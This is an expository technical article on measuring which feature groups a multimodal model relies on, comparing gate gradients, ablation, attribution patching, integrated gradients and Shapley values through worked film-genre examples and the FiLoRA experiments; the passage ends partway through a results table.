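# Gate-Perturbation and Ablation Tests of Which Feature Groups a Multimodal Model Depends On

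## What it means for a prediction to depend on a group of features

A multimodal model is a machine-learning system that produces a single prediction or response from more than one kind of data, such as text, images and sound. These kinds of data often support the same answer, so researchers cannot tell from a correct prediction alone which evidence produced it. A prediction depends on a group of features if changing that group, with everything else held fixed, would change the prediction. Researchers test for this by altering part of the input or of the model's internal computation and measuring how much the probability of the answer changes.

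*Gated Multimodal Units for Information Fusion* (Arevalo, Montes-y-Gómez and colleagues, 2017) released MM-IMDb, a dataset of 25,959 films with a plot summary, a poster and a list of genres for each. Suppose a model receives a summary about a family trapped in a haunted house and a nearly black poster, and predicts "horror". The plot makes this a horror film. The poster's colour is only correlated with the genre, because designers often pick dark colours for horror, but the same film with a pastel poster would still be horror. *FiLoRA* (Chung, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives poster colour and typography as examples of such cues.

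Core features, such as the plot here, are relevant to the task because of what they mean. Spurious features, such as poster colour, predict the label in the data but are irrelevant to the task. A "feature group" can be a named set of cues (plot content, poster appearance) or the internal components that researchers have assigned to those cues. Researchers need experiments to determine whether the components assigned to the poster handle the poster and nothing else.

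### Log-probability, gates and ablation

For each possible answer the model outputs a probability. The log-probability change is the natural logarithm of the answer's probability with an intervention, minus the natural logarithm of its probability without one. The unit is the nat. For example:

- without the intervention, P(horror) = 0.80 and ln 0.80 ≈ −0.223
- with the intervention, P(horror) = 0.40 and ln 0.40 ≈ −0.916

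The change is −0.693 nats, which means that the probability has halved. A fall from 0.02 to 0.01 gives the same figure. This measure can change even when the number of correct answers does not. If several other genres share the remaining 0.60, horror may still be the most probable genre at 0.40, and the prediction still counts as correct.

A gate is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that scales how much one internal component contributes to the computation. In the two-input unit that Arevalo and colleagues designed, the output is

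h = z·h_v + (1 − z)·h_t

where h_v comes from the poster, h_t comes from the plot, and the network computes the gate z from both. The two weights add up to one, so turning the poster up turns the plot down.

Chung and colleagues attach gates to something else, the updates of low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA is a cheap way to adapt a trained model. It leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds a trainable update BAᵀ, where A and B are matrices with only a few columns. For a 4,000 × 4,000 weight matrix and 8 columns, that means 64,000 trainable numbers instead of 16 million. In FiLoRA each feature group has its own update and its own gate g:

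W′ = W + Σ g·BAᵀ, summed over the groups

Setting the poster group's gate to zero removes that group's update. It leaves W in place, along with whatever W already does with posters.

Ablation means setting an internal component to zero, to its average value or to its value on another input, and then rerunning the model. This is usually a much larger change than a small adjustment to a gate.

### Why accuracy and correlation leave the question open

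If plot and poster colour both indicate the right genre for nearly every film in a test set, a model that uses only the plot will score about the same as one that uses only the colour. Training does not determine which model results. *Underspecification* means that one training procedure can yield many models that perform alike on held-out data but differ elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports tests for stereotype-based shortcuts in language models fine-tuned with different random seeds. The results suggest that a model's architecture does not force it to use shortcuts, and that shortcut use can arise because the specification leaves the choice open.

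A model can score well on a multimodal benchmark without seeing its images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of 2025 the questions from six image and video benchmarks without the images or videos. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the visual input. The same team trained a small text-only model on a chest X-ray benchmark without the images, and it outscored both the leading multimodal models and radiologists on held-out questions. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a model used the image, though these results do not prove that multimodal models disregard images when they have them.

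Correlations in the data also do not show which features a model depends on. Chung and colleagues ranked groups of cues by mutual information, a measure of how much knowing a cue reduces uncertainty about the label. Several of the 20 highest-ranked groups consisted mostly of spurious cues. In MM-IMDb, features of appearance and environment were more informative about genre than several groups made up mostly of core cues. These rankings describe the dataset, and a model trained on it may or may not use those correlations.

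A feature can predict the label well without affecting a model's output. In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, with 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical bars green. Given enough training data, the network made the same prediction when they swapped only a bar's colour.

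A model can also favour a cue that predicts the label less well than another. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish how well a cue predicts the label from how easily a model can extract it, which they call availability. They generated images containing a circle and a square, and the colour of each shape predicted the label. When the circle was larger, the image classifier ResNet-18 favoured the circle's colour even where the square's colour was the better predictor. A poster's palette covers most of its surface, so it may be highly available.

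### Observation and intervention

One could instead run the model on thousands of real films and check whether it outputs "horror" more often when the poster is dark. It probably will, even if it uses only the plot, because a film's genre influences both its plot and its poster, so dark posters tend to accompany frightening plots. Such a common cause is called a confounder. In *Debiasing Multimodal Models via Causal Information Minimization*, Patil, Maharana and Bansal (2023) use the notation of causal inference to state that, for multimodal models, P(A | M) generally differs from P(A | do(M)) when there is a confounder. P(A | M) is how often A occurs in cases where M happens to hold, while P(A | do(M)) is how often A occurs when someone sets M from outside.

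To set the poster colour from outside, we recolour the poster, keep the plot, and run the model again. Goyal and colleagues define the causal effect of a concept as the average output with the concept inserted minus the average output with it removed. In their example, cars and bicycles tend to appear together in a dataset. If editing the cars out of the pictures leaves the "bicycle" output almost unchanged, the model does not use cars to recognise bicycles, even though the two are correlated. The definition assumes that we can change one concept without changing the others. That may be hard with a real poster, where a new palette can also make the title unreadable.

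Neural networks are unusually good subjects for experiments of this kind. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that researchers know a network's causal structure down to the individual parameter, can read every variable and can intervene repeatedly and quickly. They can also run the same film through a model twice, whereas they can rarely test the same patient both with and without a treatment, as Pearl (2013) points out in *Direct and Indirect Effects*.

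*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller et al., 2026) sorts claims about models by the evidence they need. Observation can support the claim that a component's activity and the "horror" output occur together. Intervening on the component can support the claim that the edit changes the output under the conditions tested, but does not by itself establish that the component is *the* mechanism for posters or that the effect will carry over to other films.

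### Necessity, sufficiency and the route through the model

"Did the model use the poster?" can mean several things. It may ask whether the answer would have changed without the poster (necessity), or whether the poster alone would have produced the answer (sufficiency). The two come apart easily, as these invented figures for one film show:

| Plot | Poster colour | P(horror) | Change from the full input |
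|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 0.90 | 0 |
| present | removed | 0.88 | −0.02 nats |
| removed | present | 0.85 | −0.06 nats |
| removed | removed | 0.10 | −2.20 nats |

Removing either the colour or the plot barely affects the prediction, because each is nearly enough by itself. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and a standard example is two rocks hitting a bottle at the same moment. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) argues that ablation studies probably overlook many components for this reason, and that finding them may require searching over sets of components. A near-zero effect from removing a single cue is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

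The reverse also occurs. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, discuss the word "not", which can be indispensable for working out whether one sentence contradicts another, although its presence alone proves nothing. They borrow two quantities from the theory of causation:

- The *probability of necessity* applies to cases that have both the feature and the label. It is the probability that the label would change if the feature took a different value.
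- The *probability of sufficiency* applies to cases that have neither. It is the probability that adding the feature would produce the label.

Both definitions concern the true label, but they can be applied to the model by replacing that label with the model's output. Comparing the two results can show where the model departs from the task. For example, changing a poster's colours never changes the film's genre, so colour has zero probability of necessity for the true genre. If colour has a high probability of necessity for the model's output, the model is relying on a feature that does not determine genre.

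Both quantities also require an intervention. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) mentions a simpler probabilistic reading, in which P(y | x) measures how sufficient x is for y. For the film model, P(y | x) would be the share of dark-poster films it labels as horror, and the confounder would again affect that share.

We can also ask whether the poster's effect runs through a particular internal component. This question belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. The poster's total effect is the whole change in the output when the poster changes. The mediated, or indirect, effect is the part that passes through a chosen component, called the mediator. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) reviews interpretability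 research in these terms. Possible mediators include neurons and attention heads, which are units that move information between positions in the input.

Pearl explains the distinction with a contraceptive pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancies, which themselves promote thrombosis, so the two routes work against each other and the total effect can hide both. His definition of the indirect effect withholds the treatment but gives the mediator the value it would have had under treatment. For the film model this takes three runs:

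1. Run the model on the film with a grey version of the poster, and record the log-probability of "horror".
2. Run it with the original dark poster, and save the component's activation.
3. Run it with the grey poster again, but put the saved activation in place of the component's own.

The effect mediated by the component is the log-probability in run 3 minus that in run 1. The total effect is the log-probability in run 2 minus that in run 1. Subtracting the mediated effect from the total does not generally give the direct effect, because the direct and mediated effects add up exactly to the total only in linear models, as *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) points out.

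Simple ablation does not show which route information took to the prediction. If setting a component to zero makes "horror" less probable, the model needed that component to give "horror" its original probability. But the component may not have carried any information about the poster. It may only have helped turn a finished decision into the word "horror".

### Who decides what is spurious

Suppose recolouring the poster lowers the log-probability of "horror" by 0.69 nats. The size of the drop doesn't show whether colour is a fair basis for judging genre. Whether a feature is "core" or "spurious" is a judgement people make about the task, and it cannot be derived from any measure of sensitivity.

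In *Salient ImageNet*, a study of image classifiers, Singla and Feizi (2021) call a visual feature core if it is always part of the object's definition, and spurious if it is likely to appear with the object but is not part of it, like the fingers in pictures of sticking plasters. They asked five crowd workers to judge each feature and took the majority answer, which was "spurious" for 160 of the 1,160 features.

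Other researchers define spurious correlations differently. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed the literature and found very few papers that used a formal causal definition. Instead, authors objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, would not hold on new data, would not be used by a person or could do harm. Poster colour doesn't make a film a horror film, and it may not predict genre for films from another country or decade. But people browsing films do use it, and it seems unlikely to harm anyone. Joshi, Pan and He use a stricter definition, in which a feature is spurious to the extent that it is insufficient for the label. By that standard, even a haunted house in the plot is partly spurious, since comedies have them too.

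### The kinds of test

Mathematical analysis shows what the derivative of the log-probability with respect to a gate measures, and when it predicts the effect of a larger change. Gate-gradient tests, such as those in *FiLoRA*, compute that derivative in a trained model. Ablation tests switch off or replace internal components and rerun the model. Input-removal tests mask, corrupt or replace evidence before the model receives it. *GUIDE* (Han, Chung and colleagues, 2026) includes targeted perturbations of this kind. Post hoc attribution scores a trained model's inputs by their importance to one prediction, for example with a saliency map that highlights influential pixels. Known-answer tests apply these measures to models or datasets built so that researchers already know which cue the prediction depends on.

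## What the derivative with respect to a gate measures

A gate gradient is the slope of the answer's log-probability as one gate changes. One forward pass, which computes the answer, and one backward pass, which computes derivatives as in training, give the gradients for all gates at once. Switching off components one at a time takes a separate forward pass for each, so researchers have used derivatives to estimate the effect of removal since the late 1980s. The estimate assumes that the log-probability changes linearly as the gate closes, and it can be badly wrong when the change is not linear.

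### From removing units to differentiating gates

Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, wanted to know which units of a trained network they could delete. They defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. Measuring this for n units on p training examples takes on the order of n × p runs. To avoid that, they multiplied each unit's output by a coefficient α. At α = 1 the unit works normally, and at α = 0 it has no influence on the rest of the network. They then approximated relevance by a derivative:

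E(α = 0) − E(α = 1) ≈ −∂E/∂α, taken at α = 1

The coefficients never actually move from 1, so the network stays as it was.

One of their test problems is a small version of the plot-and-poster problem. A network had four inputs, A to D, whose correlations with the correct output were 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. It needed only A. After training, the connection weights (3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01) followed the correlations, as if the network used three of the inputs. Removing A raised the error by 5.36, while removing any of the others barely changed it. The derivative was 0.46 for A and between −0.03 and 0.01 for the rest. It was largest for the input that the network depended on, but was less than a tenth of the actual increase in error.

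In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) applied the same idea to attention heads. They multiplied each head's output by a mask ξ, normally 1, and scored the head by the average absolute value of the derivative of the loss with respect to ξ. When the loss is the negative log-probability of the right answer, this score is the average absolute gate gradient at a fully open gate. They removed about 20% of the heads from a translation model and 40% from the language model BERT, starting with the lowest-scoring heads, without a noticeable drop in performance.

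The measure that Chung and colleagues use in FiLoRA has the same form. They call it reliance sensitivity (RS):

RS = average over examples of |∂ log p(y | x, I) / ∂g|

where x is the input, I the instruction, y the target answer and g the gate of one feature group. *GUIDE* uses the same name for the effect of perturbing the input, so "gate RS" is a safer label for the gradient. FiLoRA's gate values depend on the instruction, whereas Michel and colleagues always took the derivative at 1.

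Attribution patching extends the idea to replacing an activation. If a component has activation a on the original film and a′ on a version with a different poster, we can write its activation as a + t(a′ − a), where t is a gate that replaces a with a′ as it goes from 0 to 1. The derivative at t = 0 is (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a, where M is the output being measured, such as a log-probability. Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching* that two forward passes and one backward pass give this derivative for every component. For each attention head at each position of a 100-token prompt in the language model GPT-2 XL, Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster than making every replacement. Nanda recommends the method for finding candidates that researchers then test exactly.

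### The gradient of a log-probability

A classifier computes a score z, called a logit, for each label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. For answer y this gives

ln p_y = z_y − ln Σ exp(z_k), summed over all labels k

Differentiating with respect to a gate g gives

∂ln p_y/∂g = ∂z_y/∂g − Σ p_k · ∂z_k/∂g

The derivative with respect to a gate is the change in the answer's own score minus the probability-weighted average change over all labels. A gate that raises every score equally therefore has a derivative of zero.

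With only two labels, let m be the margin, the answer's score minus the other label's score, and let p be the answer's probability. The formula becomes

∂ln p/∂g = (1 − p) · ∂m/∂g

The first factor depends only on how confident the model already is. At p = 0.5 the log-probability changes half as fast as the margin, and at p = 0.99 a hundredth as fast. The second factor is the gate's effect on the balance of evidence.

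For a gated LoRA update, ∂m/∂g is a sum over all the weights that the update modifies. Each term is an entry of BAᵀ multiplied by the derivative of the margin with respect to the corresponding weight. FiLoRA uses one gate for a group's updates in all layers, so the sum spans layers, and a positive effect in one layer can cancel a negative one in another. The frozen matrix W has no term in the sum, so the gradient does not measure how W itself processes posters.

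*Weight Patching* (2026) uses the same kind of product to search for the heads and neurons behind a skill that a model gained in fine-tuning. It takes the gradient at the base model, before adding the weight change, which corresponds to a closed gate. FiLoRA takes it at the gate value set by the instruction. This choice affects the gradient whenever the log-probability is a curved function of the gate.

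### Confident predictions

Suppose the margin for "horror" against "comedy" is

m = 4·g_core + 1·g_spur

with both gates at 1. The plot group contributes four times as much as the poster group. The margin is 5, so p ≈ 0.9933 and 1 − p ≈ 0.0067.

| | Core gate | Spurious gate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.027 | 0.007 | 4 to 1 |
| Margin after closing the gate | 1 | 4 | |
| Loss of log-probability after closing it | 0.307 nats | 0.011 nats | 27 to 1 |

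The gradient predicts that closing the core gate will lower the log-probability by 0.027 nats, but the actual drop is eleven times that. For the spurious gate, the actual drop is less than twice the prediction. The errors differ because the log-probability barely changes with the margin when the margin is large, and changes faster when it is small. Closing the core gate shrinks the margin enough to reach the steep part of this curve, while closing the spurious gate leaves it on the flat part.

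Both ratios are correct. The groups contribute to the margin in a ratio of 4 to 1, and removing them from this starting point lowers the log-probability in a ratio of 27 to 1. The two figures conflict only if someone reads the gradient as an estimate of the effect of removal. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that log-probability can saturate in this way, and they favour the difference between two logits, which is the margin when there are two labels. On that measure, the gradients and the drops from removal would both be 4 and 1. Changing the measure removes the curvature of the final softmax but leaves any curvature inside the network.

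The model's confidence also affects averages over examples. Suppose ∂m/∂g = 4 for the plot gate on each of 100 films, and the model gives the right genre a probability of 0.99 for 90 films and 0.10 for the other ten. The gradient is 0.04 for each of the 90 and 3.6 for each of the ten. The average is about 0.40, and 91% of it comes from the ten films the model gets wrong. A high gate RS for the plot could therefore reflect the model's errors more than its usual predictions.

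Mozer and Smolensky had a similar problem. They trained a network with two hidden units, one for a rule that covered fifteen cases and one for a single exception. When they measured error as the absolute distance from the target, the estimated relevance was 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. With squared error, the estimates were 0.029 and 0.033, which ranked the exception unit higher. The network always learned the exception last, so its error there was still comparatively large, while the squared-error derivative was almost zero on the fifteen cases it had learned well. The derivative of a log-probability also shrinks on well-learned examples, but more slowly than that of a squared error.

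The same flattening can occur inside the network. An attention head distributes its attention over positions with a softmax. When nearly all of the attention falls on one position, a small change in the inputs has almost no effect, but a large change may redirect it completely. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that attribution patching misses many important components for this reason. They fixed most of these cases by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network, which took less compute than two extra forward passes.

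### Redundant groups

Gradients also miss overdetermination. Suppose that either the plot or the poster is enough for the full margin:

m = 4·(g_c + g_s − g_c·g_s)

The bracket equals 1 if either gate is fully open and 0 if both are closed. With both gates at 1, the derivative of the margin with respect to g_c is 4·(1 − g_s) = 0, and the derivative with respect to g_s is also 0. Closing either gate alone leaves the loss unchanged because the other gate keeps the margin at 4. Closing both reduces the margin to 0 and raises the loss by about 0.675 nats.

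Using the margin instead of the log-probability does not help, because the margin's derivative is zero. *HydraHead* (2026) notes that removing one attention head from a language model can understate the head's role in the same way, because a backup head compensates.

A gradient can also be near zero because a component has two effects that almost cancel. Suppose it raises the answer's log-probability by 10 units directly and lowers it by 9.5 through later layers, for a true total of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the second effect by just 5%, the estimate falls to 0.025, a twentieth of the true value. Kramár and colleagues traced some of their worst misses to such cancellation. Their remedy repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. This can recover an effect hidden by cancellation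 in later layers. It would not reveal two gates that can each replace the other, because both gradients in the example above are exactly zero before any cancellation occurs.

### Dependence on scale

In a gated LoRA model, the computation depends on the product of the gate and its update. Halving the gate and doubling the update gives exactly the same predictions. Take a group that contributes g·u to the margin, where u stands for the size of its update:

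| | Gate g | Update u | Contribution g·u | Gradient of the margin | Gate × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Version 2 | 0.4 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 |

The gradient doubles although the model behaves identically, but the gate times the gradient stays the same. This product also estimates the effect of closing the gate, because closing a gate from 0.8 moves it by 0.8, not 1. The gradient and the product were equal for Michel and colleagues because every mask equalled 1. They can differ in FiLoRA because its gates vary, and gate RS uses the gradient alone.

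The classification loss is the same for both versions. FiLoRA's optional penalty on the gate values differs between them, but Chung and colleagues describe it as weak. So if the plot group has a higher gate RS than the poster group, part of the difference may reflect how training happened to divide each product between gate and update. Comparing the *same* group under two instructions is safer because the update is identical in both conditions, and any rescaling multiplies both RS values by the same factor.

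The gradient also measures something different from gate times gradient. Suppose an instruction to ignore the poster lowers its gate to 0.02 while u remains 5. Gate times gradient is then 0.1, which is how much the poster group now contributes to the margin. The gradient is still 5, because it measures how strongly the prediction would respond if someone opened the gate again.

### What absolute values and averages hide

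At the end of training, a small change in any trained parameter leaves the average training loss almost unchanged. Le Cun, Denker and Solla's *Optimal Brain Damage* therefore uses second derivatives instead of first derivatives to choose which weights to delete from a trained network. The same reasoning applies to a gated update, because scaling a group's gates on all examples has the same effect as scaling its update, which training has already adjusted. If training has converged, the average of gate times signed gradient over the training data must be about zero for both the plot and the poster, however much the model depends on either.

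Taking absolute values before averaging prevents positive and negative gradients from cancelling. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) observe in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* that the signed average tends to zero while the average size does not. If the values follow a bell curve centred on zero, their average size is about 0.8 times their standard deviation. The mean absolute gradient in a trained model therefore largely measures how much the gradient varies in sign and size across examples. Molchanov and colleagues found this useful for pruning, but in a study of dependence, a feature group that helps a little on every film may score lower than one that helps on some films and hurts on others.

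Losing the sign can hide the fact that a component does harm. In the translation model that Michel and colleagues studied, removing a single encoder self-attention head made a statistically significant difference for only 8 of 96 heads, and for four of those the translations got better. A measure of absolute size would class all eight as important, without separating the harmful heads from the useful ones.

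A spurious cue is especially likely to have both signs, because it supports the right answer where it agrees with the label and opposes it elsewhere. Suppose the plot always adds 4 to the margin for "horror". On 90% of horror films the poster is dark and adds 1, and on the other 10% it is pastel and subtracts 1. With both gates open:

| | Margin | Poster gradient | Effect of closing the poster gate |
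|---|---|---|---|
| Dark poster (90%) | 5 | +0.007 | −0.011 nats |
| Pastel poster (10%) | 3 | −0.047 | +0.030 nats |

The signed average of the gradient is 0.001, which makes the poster look irrelevant. The absolute average is 0.011, and the pastel posters account for 44% of it. A reader can't tell from either average that the poster misleads the model on a tenth of the films. Separate signed averages for the two kinds of film would show this, but someone has to label the posters first.

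### How accurate the estimates are in trained models

Most measurements of accuracy concern attribution patching in language models. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and exact effects for connections between components and found a weak relationship (R² = 0.27), with estimates about twice too large on average. In the film example, the estimates were too small. The same curve can produce both errors, because a gradient overstates the effect when taken at the steep end and understates it when taken at the flat end. With both gates at 0, for example, the model gives "horror" a probability of 0.5 and the core gradient is 2, but opening the core gate alone adds only 0.675 nats.

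Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, used the log-probability of the correct next word as the output measure, so their results are directly relevant to gate gradients. They tested 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. Factual recall was the hardest task, with errors of at least 42% in every model they tested on it. In GPT-2, one attention head that helps detect repeated names ranked 7th by its exact effect but 27th by its estimated effect, which was 4.4 times too small.

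They traced most of the error to curvature in the part of the network after the component. If δ is the change in the activation and H the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure, then

true effect = first-order estimate + ½·δᵀHδ + remainder

A second backward pass gives the middle term. The size of this term divided by the size of the first-order estimate is a warning score, and Zhang and Wang treat values above 0.3 as suspicious. In the film example, the score is 2.0 for the core gate and 0.5 for the spurious gate, so both exceed the threshold. On the language model Pythia-410M, this threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the estimates it flagged were off by that much.

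Adding the middle term to the estimate helps less when the step is large. For the core gate, it raises the predicted increase in loss from 0.027 to 0.080 nats, still far below the actual 0.307. Zhang and Wang found that the correction increased the error from 22% to 47% on one Pythia-410M task. Splitting the change into five smaller steps and correcting each one reduced the error to 18%. On the easiest task, a single correction reduced the error from 7.4% to 0.6%.

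Averaging over more examples may not help either. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many components' errors on a single prompt have the same sign and that a component's error tends to recur from prompt to prompt. In a demonstration on GPT-2, four components produced 80% of the total error. Because the errors recur, a few exact measurements can correct estimates for other prompts. This correction reduced the error of average effects by 75–79% on a fact-recall task, but increased the error by 52% on another task with one of the two models, so a correction learned from some examples also needs checking on others.

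There is less evidence from multimodal models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) examined models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. For one of them, π0.5, the correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.089 and not statistically significant. Changes to the instruction that concerned direction had the largest positive estimated effect of all the changes tested, but their exact effect was negative. These estimates were for replacing activations, and estimates for a gate on a LoRA update may be more or less accurate. The result is still a good reason to check gate gradients against the effects of actual gate changes in any new multimodal model.

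### Larger steps, paths and combinations

The simplest fix is to change the gate's value and run the model again. Lowering the core gate from 1 to 0.5 raises the loss by 0.042 nats, while doing the same to the spurious gate raises it by 0.004. Repeating this at several settings traces the curve and shows where it bends. Each setting of each gate takes one forward pass per example.

Another repair is to integrate a gate's gradient from 0 to 1 with the other gates fixed, which gives the exact effect of opening that gate. For a single gate, two forward passes give the same number with less computation, but one gradient from the middle of the path can be a good shortcut. In the film example, the gradients at a gate value of 0.5 are 0.190 for the core gate and 0.011 for the spurious gate, much closer to the true effects of 0.307 and 0.011 than the gradients at 1. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) also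 found that midpoint gradients came close to the measured effect of replacing an activation, though it treats the accuracy of first-order estimates as only partly settled.

Integration is more useful when all the gates move together from 0 to 1. This method, called integrated gradients, divides the total change among the gates. In the redundant example, the gradients are zero only at the end of the path, so each gate receives half of the 0.675 nats. With S points on the path, the method takes S forward and S backward passes for all gates together.

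Joint ablation closes several gates at once, which directly tests for redundancy. Testing every pair among n gates takes n(n − 1)/2 forward passes. A Shapley value summarises all the combinations in one number per gate. It is the average amount a gate adds to the log-probability when the gates are opened one by one, starting with all of them closed, over all possible orders. With two gates there are two orders. Opening the core gate adds 0.675 nats if it comes first and 0.307 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.491. For the spurious gate the additions are 0.380 and 0.011, which average to 0.196.

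| Measure | Core | Spurious | Ratio | Redundant example, each gate | Passes per example for n gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at 1 | 0.027 | 0.007 | 4 to 1 | 0 | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Lowering one gate to 0.5 | 0.042 | 0.004 | 10 to 1 | 0 | n + 1 forward |
| Closing one gate | 0.307 | 0.011 | 27 to 1 | 0 | n + 1 forward |
| Integrated gradients, all gates together | 0.549 | 0.137 | 4 to 1 | 0.337 | S forward, S backward |
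| Shapley value | 0.491 | 0.196 | 2.5 to 1 | 0.337 | 2ⁿ forward |

The model is the same in every row, yet the core group appears from 2.5 to 27 times as important as the spurious one because the measures start from different gate settings. Closing one gate tests whether a group is necessary while the rest of the model is intact, and by this test the poster group seems almost unnecessary. But opening only its gate when both are closed raises the probability of "horror" from 0.50 to 0.73, so the group has a substantial effect when the plot group is absent. The Shapley value averages these two results, which hides the difference between them.

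Computation time is a serious obstacle when a model has many components. Molchanov and colleagues worked with an image classifier that has 4,224 feature maps, so an exact search over combinations would take 2⁴²²⁴ evaluations. Zhang and Wang estimate that, in models with 8 billion parameters or more, running integrated gradients with ten steps for each head would take about 25 days on one graphics processor for a single task. With only four gates, one each for semantic content, visual appearance, sound and background, there are 16 combinations of open and closed. Running all 16 on each of 1,000 films takes 16,000 forward passes, which is enough to calculate the effect of closing each gate alone, the effect of closing any set of gates together, and the exact Shapley values. However, some of these combinations may never have occurred in training, and the model can respond to them in ways it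 never does in normal use.

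## Gate gradients in trained multimodal models: the FiLoRA experiments

Chung and colleagues measured gate gradients in six multimodal models that they had adapted to recognise film genres or actors' emotions. In the main results, the log-probability of the right answer was 2 to 2.6 times as sensitive to the core gates as to the spurious gates, and an instruction to ignore core features made it more sensitive to the spurious gates. The experiments show that an instruction can change which added components a prediction is sensitive to. They are weaker evidence about whether the prediction depends on a film's plot or its poster, because the team trained the components to match their labels and then measured the effect of very small changes in the gates.

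### From an instruction to a prediction

FiLoRA stands for Focus-and-Ignore LoRA. In an earlier text-only method with a similar aim, Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2025) trained language models to respond differently depending on which features an instruction tells them to use and which to ignore (*Focus On This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*). FiLoRA passes the instruction through gates, whose values researchers can change or differentiate with respect to.

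For film genres, the team used a reduced version of MM-IMDb. The other two classification datasets, CREMA-D and RAVDESS, consist of audio-visual recordings of actors expressing emotions, and the model has to name the emotion. Training on one example goes as follows:

1. The example comes with an instruction, such as "focus on the story and ignore the poster's colours". A multimodal model wrote 1,000 instructions for each dataset, using real examples from it.
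2. A small separate network, the instruction encoder, turns the instruction into one number per feature group. A sigmoid function maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, which becomes that group's gate. The gates depend on the instruction alone, so two films with the same instruction get the same gates. A group's gate also has the same value in every layer.
3. FiLoRA adds the gated LoRA updates to the frozen weights of the original model, called the backbone.
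4. The adapted model predicts a label. If the instruction emphasises core features, the training target is the true label. If it emphasises spurious features, the target is a *proxy label*.
5. Training adjusts the LoRA updates and the instruction encoder to make the target more probable. The backbone does not change.

Before training, Chung and colleagues generated the proxy labels by prompting a separate, frozen vision-language model to classify each example using only certain cues. For films, these were the poster's colours, typography and layout. For the emotion recordings, they included pitch statistics, changes in acoustic energy and coarse visual attributes. The team also restricted the input, because models do not always follow instructions to ignore information. They describe the resulting labels as leaning towards spurious cues.

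If the haunted-house film from before instead had a pastel poster, the target would be "horror" under an instruction to focus on the story, but might be "comedy" under an instruction to focus on the poster. The film and the list of possible genres stay the same, and only the wording of the instruction indicates which target applies.

The weak, optional penalty on the gate values enters the training loss as follows:

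loss = cross-entropy + λ · Σ α·g, summed over the groups

Cross-entropy is the negative log-probability of the target, and λ weights the second term. A positive α penalizes an open gate, so training lowers the gate, and a negative α raises it. Because α depends on the instruction, the second term can push each gate up or down to match the instruction.

### Gate modulation range and gate RS

The *gate modulation range* (GMR) is the average distance a gate moves between an instruction to focus on its feature group and an instruction to ignore it:

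GMR = average of |g(focus) − g(ignore)|

On MM-IMDb, the core gates moved by 0.42 and the spurious gates by 0.47; on RAVDESS, the figures were 0.35 and 0.39. A gate can move far without affecting the prediction, for example if the update it gates is close to zero, so the team also reports gate RS, the average absolute gate gradient. The answer here is the true label, because the team evaluates everything against the original labels, including under instructions that had proxy targets in training.

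| Dataset | Core gate RS | Spurious gate RS | Ratio | Probability factor for a full gate opening, core / spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-IMDb | 0.18 | 0.07 | 2.6 | 1.20 / 1.07 |
| CREMA-D | 0.16 | 0.08 | 2.0 | 1.17 / 1.08 |
| RAVDESS | 0.14 | 0.06 | 2.3 | 1.15 / 1.06 |

The last column converts the derivatives into probabilities, assuming the log-probability changes linearly with the gate value. With a derivative of 0.18, opening one gate from 0 to 1 would change the log-probability by 0.18 nats, which multiplies or divides the probability by e^0.18, or about 1.2. A probability of 0.50 would become 0.60 or 0.42, but Gate RS does not show which because it discards the sign. For a spurious gate on MM-IMDb, 0.50 would become 0.54 or 0.47.

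The instructions do not open the gates all the way. Multiplying each gate RS by the corresponding GMR gives a rough estimate of their effect, about 0.076 nats for a core gate and 0.033 nats for a spurious one, or changes of about 8% and 3% in the probability. These effects are small, but they apply to one gate at a time. The published figures are averages over several groups of each kind, whose effects could add up or cancel when all the gates move together.

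Chung and colleagues emphasise that spurious gates respond to the instructions about as much as core gates do, but predictions are much less sensitive to the spurious gates. They take this as a sign that gate RS measures something that gate movement alone would miss. However, gate RS also depends on scale, which may explain part of the difference between core and spurious groups.

### What happens when the instruction changes

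Comparing one group under different instructions avoids the scaling problem. The team reports these averages:

| Instruction | Core gate RS | Spurious gate RS | Core / spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on core features | 0.184 | 0.071 | 2.59 |
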